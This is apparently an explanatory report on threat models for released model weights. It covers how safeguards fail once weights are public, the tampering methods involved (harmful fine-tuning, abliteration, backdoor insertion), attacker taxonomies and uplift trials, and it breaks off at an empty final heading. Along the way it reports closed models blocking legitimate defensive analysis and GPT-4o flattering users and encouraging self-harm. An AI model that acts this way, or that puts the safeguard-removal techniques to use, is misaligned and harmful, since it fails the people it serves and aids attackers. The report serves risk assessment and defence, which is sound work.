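# Threat models for released model weights: naive attackers, informed attackers and state-level adversaries

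## What happens to a model's safeguards when its weights are released

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude is a closed-weight model, which customers can reach only through services that Anthropic oversees. A developer who publishes weights gives up control over who uses the model and for what, and loses most of the safeguards that surround a closed model. Any remaining safeguards must be built into the model before release, so the developer must decide in advance whom those safeguards should stop.

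That decision rests on a threat model, a stated assumption about who attacks, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. One rough threat model is a person with no training in machine learning who has a home computer and a free weekend and wants working malware. Another is an intelligence service that can train its own model. A safeguard that stops the first attacker may not slow the second at all.

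### Weights and degrees of access

A model's weights are the numbers, billions or more, that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with the weights file and ordinary software to run it has the whole working model.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ways developers can release a model by how much access they give. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next levels offer a chat application, then an interface through which a customer's own programs can send requests, then an interface that also lets the customer fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of data). Developers can go further and let users download the weights, which is the step that matters for misuse. At the most open level, they also release the training code and data, with no restrictions on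 use. Most models called "open source" are less open than this. Llama, for instance, has a restrictive licence and comes without its training code.

Attackers can also steal weights that a company has not released. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are on average more capable than open ones, which makes them a target for everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Theft needs a separate threat model. Defending against it means guarding facilities, protecting hardware supply chains and checking insiders. These measures don't protect published weights, which a state can download like anyone else.

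### Controls that end at release

When a model is available only through its developer's service, every request passes through computers the developer controls, and nearly all the usual safeguards depend on this. Filters can block harmful prompts and answers. The developer can ask customers to identify themselves, watch for misuse and close accounts. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then used what it found to strengthen its safeguards.

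The company can also change the model or withdraw it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version.

After release, users' requests no longer reach the developer, so these controls stop working. A filter is a separate program that a user can choose not to run. There are no accounts to check or close, and nobody else can see how someone uses the model on a private machine. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but this does not affect copies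 that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI cannot reverse that release the way it reversed the GPT-4o update.

Some closed services also offer fine-tuning, and researchers have used it to draw harmful behaviour out of closed models, although the provider can inspect what customers submit. A filter is still worth shipping with an open model, even though anyone can remove it. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute says such filters prevent accidental harm and misuse by unsophisticated people, and give honest developers something to build into their products.

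### Refusal training

Every copy of a released model comes with the safeguards that training has put into its weights. These are weight-space defences, and the most common is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

Refusal training comes late in a model's development. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model processes trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) and acquires most of its knowledge. Shorter stages, together called post-training, then shape how it behaves. In refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until refusal becomes the likely response. This changes the model's answers but creates little training pressure to remove the knowledge of chemistry or programming that a full answer would have used. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove once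 a model has absorbed it.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (November 2026) examined what remains inside a model after fine-tuning on harmful examples has made its refusals fail. The test used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests about cybersecurity. It reports that in all three models the probe's score in the later layers stayed above 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. The models complied with the great majority of harmful requests even though the information that marked those requests as harmful was still there. The probe measured recognition of harm, not dangerous knowledge, but the result shows that the link from recognition to refusal can break while the rest of the model stays intact.

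A model may also decline because it has no answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) treats this and safety refusal as separate behaviours and trains both into the same models to compare them. The difference matters a lot to an attacker, because getting past a safety refusal may yield a correct answer, while getting past "I don't know" can yield only a guess.

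In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three post-training methods for teaching models to refuse, using three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They looked for refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, did not reduce general ability, and could be corrected by developers with small edits. No method met all three criteria, and they warn against treating current post-training as a reliable defence. AISI's results with a much larger model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, were no more encouraging. In cybersecurity tests in mid-2026, the model refused only occasionally, and testers got past those refusals by asking again a few times (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

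### Kinds of tampering

A jailbreak is an attack that works through the prompt alone, such as repeating a request or wording it cleverly. It leaves the model unchanged, and closed models are vulnerable to it too. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for tampering, defines tampering as modifying a model's weights or its latent representations, the internal activity that carries information from layer to layer. A model can resist jailbreaks well and still be vulnerable to tampering. The US standards institute NIST (2026) cautioned in its evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however well it withstands prompt-based attacks.

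The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the interventions that a developer should expect:

- Fine-tuning trains the model further, on harmful examples or sometimes on innocent ones that wear the refusals down by accident.
- Steering shifts the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the stored weights alone.
- Model editing rewrites selected weights to change a particular behaviour.
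- Pruning deletes weights, and the ones that support refusal may go with them.
- Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits a smaller machine, which can disturb its safety behaviour.
- Distillation trains another model to imitate this one, possibly with the abilities and without the refusals.
- Merging combines the weights of several models into one.
- Backdoor insertion plants a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger later sets off.

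Several of these are routine engineering, so a safeguard can fail with no attacker involved. Once one person has removed a model's refusals, they can upload the modified copy for anyone who can download a file. Thousands of such copies are in circulation. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. In their view, a weight-space defence can at best make harmful fine-tuning burdensome, so whether it stops a given attacker depends on how much burden that attacker will bear.

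When a released model's safeguards are too easy to remove, a defender can add a measure that works outside the model. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can screen its orders for dangerous sequences. This screening works the same way whichever model the customer consulted and whatever anyone had done to its weights.

### Uplift and marginal risk

How much a failed safeguard matters depends on what the attacker gains. Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with the model than without it. Measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't, and testing the model alone is only a stand-in. For example, DualChem, a test that Scale AI built with a US government centre, has 600 questions on chemistry with both good and bad uses. The best models answer about 67% of them correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark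 through CAISSI partnership*, but that score doesn't show how much the models would help a novice.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other sources. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing a harmful project unaided and a 5% chance with a new open-weight model. The new model's uplift is three percentage points. If the novice already has a 4.5% chance with an older model that anyone can download, the marginal risk of the new release is only half a point.

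So a developer can correctly call a release acceptable because it adds little risk. But small additions accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Ten more releases that each add half a percentage point would take the invented novice from 5% to 10%, and all ten would have passed the same test. Bengio and colleagues also warn that marginal risk is hard to estimate in practice because it depends on what people do with a model after its release.

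### How close open models are to closed ones

Marginal risk falls when comparable models are already public, and the strongest open releases are comparable to closed models whose safeguards still work. Open models now trail closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap using an index that combines many tests. The lag is the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached a leading open model's score and 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Developers may have had unreleased models at these levels even earlier.

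The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry places the best open model on the group's cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are similarly uneven. In the benchmark table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, it leads OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 65.7 to 58.2 on a test of command-line work but trails it 74.7 to 100 on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

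The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public data and eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models, knowingly or not, to questions they can see. A single figure for the gap therefore overstates the ability of open models on some tasks and understates it on others. A fair estimate is three months for general ability and more than six months for cyberattacks.

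An attacker with little money can download a released model but cannot always run it. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report whose suggested set-up for it needs 64 or more specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top score on the report's index. Attackers who can pay can rent computers from a cloud provider to run the larger models.

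### What openness is good for

The properties that defeat the safeguards are also the reason people want these models. A hospital or a law firm can run one on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. Developers can adapt it to a minority language or a narrow task, and they can rely on it because no provider can alter or retire their copy. Groups that could never afford to train such a model can build on one, and safety researchers can examine its internals, which some of AISI's own work requires. These models are also often cheaper to use, and attackers pay the same prices as everyone else. AISI put the cost of one long run of a simulated network attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

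Open models have already helped in defence. CBS News reports that when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified their analysis as an attack and blocked it. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied days later that he doubted open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought it at least as likely that they make it harder.

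## How to describe attackers by skill, knowledge and resources

A threat model needs a clear description of the attacker, because a term like "low-skilled" might mean someone who has never trained a model or someone who has never worked in a laboratory. A usable description is specific enough that two teams working independently would build much the same test from it, and few developers have published one.

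### Attackers in developers' safety policies

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reviewed the frontier safety policies of the twelve developers that had published them by 21 April 2026. In these policies, companies set out how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. Zhang collected every description of an attacker who might use a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

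The start-up Magic gave one of the most specific descriptions: a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Amazon and Microsoft defined some of their labels by education. Microsoft's CBRN expert, for example, has a PhD in a related field. Elsewhere, companies referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without explaining the terms, or simply to terrorists and professional hackers. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, and Anthropic described several, but only for CBRN weapons.

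Several of these companies also promise realistic testing. OpenAI, for instance, aims to approximate the high end of what attackers would do to get harmful abilities out of a model. Zhang objects that nobody can check whether a test is realistic without knowing which attacker it imitates. Whether a tester should give the model 5 attempts at a task or 100 depends on the attacker's time and money.

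The largest gap concerns open-weight models. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no account of the attackers they expect, although they cannot correct a mistake after release. The survey included only companies with published policies, so it can't show what DeepSeek's staff assume in private. It did include OpenAI and Meta, which have both released weights. The developers' technical reports suggest the same gap. Casper and colleagues found that most reports on leading open-weight models contain no tests of tampering. The only such model they knew of with a published pre-release test of adversarial fine-tuning was OpenAI's gpt-oss.

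### Six attributes of an attacker

Zhang proposes that developers score every attacker on the same six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | S1 writes prompts in existing applications; S2 runs a model on their own machines; S3 builds tools and automated workflows around models; S4 changes a model's weights; S5 achieves what the field thought impossible |
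| Prior domain knowledge (P) | P1 has none; P2 knows the concepts and can follow a protocol; P3 has some specific expertise and can plan an approach; P4 carries out the work and solves problems alone; P5 has intuitive mastery and innovates |
| Organisational capacity (C) | C1 one person or a cluster of up to four; C2 about 4 to 12 people with an informal leader; C3 12 to 30 with defined roles; C4 30 to 100 under central command; C5 100 or more, with knowledge that outlasts individual members |
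| Operational infrastructure (I) | I1 uses what the public can get; I2 has access to restricted equipment that someone else controls; I3 owns purpose-built equipment; I4 runs large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity (F) | F1 under $1,000; F2 $1,000 to $50,000; F3 $50,000 to $1 million; F4 $1 million to $10 million; F5 above $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | T1 under a day; T2 a day to a week; T3 a week to a month; T4 one to six months; T5 longer than six months |

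A finished profile lists six scores, with a range such as T1–T3 wherever the developer is unsure. Infrastructure covers what the attacker already controls, and financial capacity covers what the attacker could still buy. For example, a student with a key to a university laboratory has access to restricted equipment but almost no money, while a gang might have $500,000 and no laboratory. The attributes are less independent than they look in a table, because over time an attacker can use money to gain infrastructure or skill, and can use either of those to make money.

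The evidence behind the tiers varies in quality. For the funding tiers, Zhang looked at what past attackers had spent, in 2026 dollars. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than the $50,000 threshold. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, which puts them in F3. Few recorded operations cost more than $10 million, and Zhang calls the top tier preliminary.

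The data behind the time tiers are weaker. A study of American terrorism recorded 1,360 cases, but only 272 had usable dates. About 5% of those 272 involved less than a day of planning, and 98% ended within three years. For cyberattacks, Zhang instead used the time intruders spent inside a network before someone detected them, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. That figure excludes preparation, when an attacker would choose and modify a model, so it probably understates how much time hackers have to work on a safeguard.

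Zhang argues that a shared vocabulary is useful even when companies have their own threat models. Companies can still disagree about which attackers matter, but common terms make the disagreement visible. Without them, two laboratories may appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers. Zhang compares this with ratings of companies' environmental and social records, where six agencies chose different attributes and produced scores whose correlations ranged from only 0.38 to 0.71.

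Zhang also wants developers to set the attacker profile before testing, as medical researchers register their analysis plans before they see any data. Otherwise a company could get a worrying result and then decide that only an implausibly rich attacker could reproduce it.

The six scores cover neither the attacker's aim, which Zhang's worked examples describe in words, nor the attacker's knowledge of the safeguard. A complete profile for released weights needs both as well as the six scores, which makes eight entries.

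### Skill with models and knowledge of the subject

An "expert" attacker may be an expert in machine learning or in the subject of the attack, and few people are both. Someone who can remove a model's refusals in an afternoon may be unable to tell whether its chemistry is right, while a chemist who would spot an error immediately may never have run a model outside a chat application. Zhang scores the two abilities separately, which experimental evidence supports.

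In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained open-weight models to behave normally until somebody edits the weights to remove their refusals. After the edit, the models answer dangerous questions fluently but often get a critical detail wrong, and nothing marks the wrong answers. In one test on a defended 14-billion-parameter model, the attacker drew 64 answers to each question and combined the details that most of them agreed on, which produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the questions. An idealised attacker who could check every detail of the 64 answers got a fully correct procedure for 41.7%. Both attackers had the same model with its refusals removed, so the large difference came from the ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

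Russinovich calls this the attacker's information budget and separates three levels. An attacker may be unable to verify an answer, able to check the details the model gives, or able to get correct details from another source when the model doesn't provide them. The defence's main claim doesn't cover the third kind of attacker. The other source could be the attacker's own training, another model or a searchable library, so a developer scoring domain knowledge should count what the attacker can look up or ask, as well as what the attacker has studied.

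Domain knowledge also changes what an attacker needs from a model. A novice needs it to fill gaps in their knowledge, while someone with years of practice may want only a planner or a second opinion. Practice matters because much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and struggle to pass it on in writing. Zhang's tiers draw on research that identifies tacit knowledge as a constraint on past weapons programmes. A profile needs a separate score for each subject, because a skilled hacker may be P4 for cyberattacks and P1 for biology.

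### RAND's five tiers of capacity

The best-known alternative to a six-part profile is a single scale. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attacks on AI companies into five tiers of operational capacity. Each tier describes a single operation, and the tiers range from an amateur's attempt to a major state's highest priority. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints these definitions but covers the theft of research methods rather than weights.

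| Tier | People | Duration | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
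| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

These tiers are poorly suited to released models because they rank attackers by their ability to steal weights. An OC5 operation can get past defences that would defeat an amateur, but that advantage disappears once anyone can download the weights. RAND left public models out of its study, reasoning that securing particular copies of them no longer has any value.

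In its safety policy, as quoted in Zhang's survey, Google DeepMind expects people with low to medium resources to gain the most help with CBRN weapons, and considers them unlikely to pose a theft threat at the OC3 level. The people who would gain most from a closed model's weights are therefore poorly placed to steal them. A developer loses this protection by publishing the weights, since those people can then obtain them without theft.

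The tiers are also based on the wrong skills for released weights. The professionals in RAND's definitions break into networks, recruit informants and carry out physical operations. Those abilities are little evidence that an organisation can retrain a language model, and no evidence that it can run a biology laboratory.

Ranking attackers on a single scale is also difficult, because each tier by definition includes the capacities of all the tiers below it. RAND acknowledges that this simplifies differences in funding, expertise, workforce and access. Real attackers can be strong in one of these and weak in another. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes terrorist groups that can be fairly well funded but have shown little technical ability. Insiders can do great damage with modest skill because they already have access, and thrill-seekers with almost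 no skill use hacking tools that other people wrote. RAND's own third tier has the same problem, since it groups ten professional hackers with a single disgruntled employee.

The headcounts, durations and budgets still usefully show what organisations of different sizes can bring to a task, but the budgets can mislead when the attacker is a state. RAND points out that a state develops a capability once and then reuses it, so a single operation costs much less than the capability behind it. A developer who classifies attackers only by the cost of one attack will mistake some states for criminal gangs.

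### Knowledge of the defence

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle don't rely on keeping their methods secret, because methods leak and are then hard to replace.

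The principle applies even more strongly to released weights. An attacker has the whole defended model and can examine it in private for as long as they like. Researchers often publish how such defences work, so the attacker may also be able to read about the one they face.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Few Steps Further* that the defender commits to a safeguard before release, while the attacker sees the weights before deciding how long to train. They cite earlier advice from security researchers that few reasonable threat models involve an attacker who can run 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000. A developer who assumes that attackers will stop after some number of training steps should be able to explain why.

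A released model contains nothing comparable to a cipher's secret key. The closest equivalent is the original model, before the developer added the safeguard. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which describes a defence against weight editing, cites Kerckhoffs in stating its assumptions. It assumes an attacker who knows that the developer used the defence and can adapt to it, but who has no copy of the original and does no fine-tuning. Russinovich also requires the original to stay private and says that a public copy would void his defence, so his method suits only a model's first release. Anyone who relies on such a secret has to protect it from theft, and RAND's tiers become useful again for that purpose.

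Attackers can be graded by how much they know about a defence. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence that rewrites users' prompts before they reach the model, describes three levels, from weakest to strongest: attackers who are unaware of the defence, those who know it exists, and those who know the exact rule it applies and can optimise against it. The experiments tested only unaware attackers, and the paper claims no robustness against those who know the rule. Although the paper concerns prompts rather than weights, the same grading can be used for attackers of released weights. There too, a good result against unaware attackers is weak evidence that a defence will withstand attackers who have studied it.

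From here on, an "informed attacker" means someone who has studied the defence. An engineer who is skilled with models but runs a standard attack and gives up when it fails has tested the safeguard no harder than a beginner would. An attacker who works out why the attack failed and changes it is a greater concern. Someone who knows nothing about the defence can still use the result of a successful attack by downloading a stripped model, a shared copy with its refusals removed, often labelled "uncensored".

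### Three working classes

A developer can't design a separate safeguard for every possible combination of scores. Three broad classes of attacker are enough for most decisions, as long as each attacker's detailed profile is kept alongside its class.

| | Naive attacker | Informed attacker | State-level adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with models | Uses ready-made tools or stripped models | Can train or edit models | Has specialist staff who can train a capable model of their own |
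| Knowledge of the defence | None | Knows how it works and adapts the attack | Knows how it works and can assign a team to study it |
| Typical organisation | One person or a small group | Anything from one person to a large criminal organisation | A permanent institution with its own or rented large-scale computing |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $10 million | Above $10 million |

The dollar boundaries are this report's working choice, and neither Zhang nor RAND divides attackers into these classes. The lower boundary matches the top of the cheapest tier in both schemes. The upper boundary roughly separates changing someone else's model from building one. Zhang puts large-scale malicious fine-tuning of open models between $1 million and $10 million, and pretraining a frontier model above that.

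Ability should count for more than money when the two suggest different categories. Editing out a model's refusals takes minutes on consumer hardware, according to Russinovich, so a person with $200 and a good understanding of the defence is an informed attacker. A person with $50,000 who can only download other people's tools is a naive attacker until they hire help. A state agency that spends $2 million on one operation is still a state-level adversary, because it still has its staff and computing if the first attempt fails.

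Zhang places anyone who changes weights in S4, the expert tier, but public tools now automate some of those changes, so an attacker can make them without understanding the weights. A better test of skill is whether the attacker can do anything when the tool fails, which an evaluator can observe.

A written profile for a naive attacker might describe someone who wants malware to extort money from small businesses, has never heard of the safeguard, and is rated S1, P2, C1, I1, F1 and T2. Another developer could then point to any entry they disagree with. The profile also sets limits on a fair test, because an evaluator who allows a rented cluster and six months is no longer testing against this attacker.

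The richest attackers in the informed class have 10,000 times as much money as the poorest, so the claim that a safeguard "resists informed attackers" is vague. A developer who has tested a safeguard against one engineer with $5,000 should report F2, and shouldn't let readers assume F4.

### Four cases

Zhang invented the first two cases below, and they keep their original scores. The other two are based on real organisations that Zhang uses to illustrate the money tiers, and their classes are estimates.

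| Case | Scores | Class by money alone | Class by full profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radicalised graduate researcher | S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4 | Naive | Naive, with strong subject knowledge |
| Small criminal group | S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2 | Informed | Naive |
| Ransomware organisation like Conti | F4 | Informed | Informed |
| Wealthy sect like Aum Shinrikyo | F5 | State-level | Informed |

The radicalised researcher has graduate training in microbiology, access to a shared university laboratory, several months and less than $1,000. A scale based on money or hacking skill would put this person at the bottom. The researcher does count as a naive attacker, with little experience of models and a need to rely on a copy whose safeguards have already been removed, but already knows much of what a novice would ask. Zhang suggests that the model would help more with planning the work and getting around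 practical obstacles than by supplying facts. A defence that depends on the attacker missing errors would also be weaker against the researcher than against an untrained person with the same laptop.

Zhang's criminal group has five members who want quick profit. They have between $50,000 and $1 million, some ability to build software around models, and a week or less. Their budget would put them in the informed class, but their technical score is too low for changing weights, and a week leaves little time to find and hire someone who can. They are therefore naive attackers as long as they keep to that schedule. They know little about their targets and would use the model mainly to research them. A single overall ranking would place the group well above the lone researcher, but the researcher ranks higher for a biological attack.

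The scores in these two profiles are debatable. Zhang gives the researcher S2, the tier for people who run their own models, but describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer applications, which sounds like S1. Zhang also gives the criminal group I3, the tier for attackers who own their equipment, but describes the group as renting it. Changing either score would not move the attacker to another class. Developers who publish scores should still explain each one in a sentence, so that readers can catch such mismatches.

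Conti, a ransomware organisation, spent about $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services. With that budget it could employ people to study a defence and adapt to it, and its hackers could judge a model's advice on breaking into networks, so it is sensible to class Conti as an informed attacker. But Conti may have known nothing about pathogens, so a developer worried about biological weapons would write a different profile for it, with the same money and a much lower score for domain knowledge.

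Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme. A present-day group with similar wealth and its own chemists would fit best near the top of the informed attackers. It would have enough money to count as a state-level adversary, but it would lack the machine learning staff and large-scale computing needed to train a capable model, so a developer would be wrong to assume that no safeguard could stop it. It would be more capable than a naive attacker because a group that plans over years can recruit someone who knows how to edit weights. A safeguard that makes tampering slow and expensive might delay the group, while one that plants errors in the model's answers would work only if the group's chemists didn't notice them.

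## Which attackers are common and which do the most harm

To choose safeguards, a developer needs to know how many attackers fall into each class, how much a released model would help them and how much damage they would do. Nobody has counted the people who misuse open-weight models, so estimates rely on download figures, experiments with volunteers and records of past attacks. Naive attackers are almost certainly the largest class, but whether they also do the most harm depends on how much a model can make up for the skills they lack.

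### Why most attackers are unskilled

A serious attack takes both motive and ability, and few people have both. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) quotes David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, who thinks the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it. Most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. Skill with models is scarce too, and an engineer who could work out how to bypass a new safeguard can usually earn a good salary legally.

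People with a motive also have little reason to learn rare skills when crude methods work. Most of the plots behind Zhang's funding tiers cost little. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that terrorists kill thousands of people every year with conventional guns and explosives.

Once weights are released, one expert can also remove a model's safeguards for thousands of unskilled people. That expert may not be an attacker. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, the developer of one popular removal tool objects that a few companies decide what is acceptable. He says this creates a "stifling intellectual climate".

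### Counting stripped models

According to the NPR story, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration is an edit to the weights that removes a model's tendency to refuse.

Both figures count listings on a single website, and WXXI News doesn't describe the counting method in more detail. They leave out copies on other sites and models stripped by methods other than abliteration, although researchers at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, found that abliteration is now the most common method on Hugging Face. They may also count some models more than once, since people often upload the same edited model in several file sizes. Although the tenfold rise is good evidence of a trend, 6,000 is a poor estimate of how many distinct stripped models exist.

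The creator of a tool that removes guardrails told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since its release in 2025, and had downloaded those models 13 million times (republished in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, May 2026). That would be an average of about 3,700 downloads per model. The figures are his own, and he has an obvious interest in the tool's popularity.

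Even an exact download count would not measure the number of attackers. One enthusiast may download twenty models to compare them, and an automated system may fetch the same file every time it restarts. The count can also be too low, because many people can share one downloaded copy. Most importantly, the count does not show why people download a model. People use stripped models to write pornography, to research cybersecurity and to simulate terrorist attacks for the police. Others may just want a model that doesn't refuse harmless requests.

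The download total is little help in estimating the number of attackers. If one in 10,000 of the 13 million downloads gave a stripped model to a new person who intended serious harm, there would be 1,300 attackers. If the share were one in a million, there would be 13. Both shares are invented, and the download figures give no reason to prefer either.

Direct evidence of misuse is anecdotal. WXXI News describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research the bombing of a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a removal tool. The chat room user and the would-be scammer both look like naive attackers, since they wanted something ready-made.

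The better-documented cases involve closed models. Breaking Defense cites the January 2025 Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas, which police described as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. Public cases probably understate the misuse of open models, because companies that run closed models can keep records of misuse, while outsiders can't see what people do with open models on their own machines.

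### What a stripped model will answer

The Financial Times also tested how easily a beginner could get such a model. Its reporters removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. In tests with Alice, an AI security company, a stripped version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

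These tests showed that a naive attacker can easily get a model that will answer harmful requests. They did not measure uplift, which is how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do. The Irish Times reports no comparison with what a search engine would have supplied, and no check on whether the code worked. That hardly matters for a story about child abuse, because the crime is complete once the model has written it. It matters more for card theft, which requires working code and a vulnerable victim, and for a chemical attack, which requires materials, a place to work and much else that text cannot supply.

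Image models are at the easy end of this range. WXXI News reports that people have generated deepfake child sexual abuse material even with popular chatbots that had safeguards in place. An offender with an open image model can attempt the same thing without a provider's filters. The image itself is illegal, so the offender needs no further skill once the model has produced it. For this crime, a developer should assume that anyone with a capable image model and no working safeguard will succeed.

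### Trials with text and code

For crimes that require more than a model's output, the best evidence of uplift comes from trials in which some people have AI and others don't. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. It compared internet searching alone with searching plus a choice of leading AI models from 2025. They worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biological security and had up to 13 hours for the longest.

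People with AI had an accuracy of just over 17%, roughly three and a half times the 5% or so for people without it. The headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Expert virologists who could search the internet but had no AI scored 22.2%.

The trial's 57 participants did different tasks depending on their background. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having AI and not having it. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, and only they were in a randomised comparison. The virology scores therefore come from a small number of people who each answered many questions.

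AI showed no benefit on one long virology task, where people with it scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would have helped mostly by finding the key scientific paper, which the organisers had already given to everyone. Refusals by some models and an accidental omission from the participants' instructions also affected this task, so the result is weak evidence. Still, it fits the idea that a model helps most when attackers don't know where to find the information they need.

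Almost 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the closed models' safeguards. If a closed model will already help an attacker, releasing an equally capable open model adds little risk. The marginal risk of an open release therefore grows as safeguards on closed models improve. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025.

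The participants were also overconfident. When people with AI said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time. A confident mistake that loses one mark on a written test can ruin weeks of work in a laboratory.

### Trials in a laboratory

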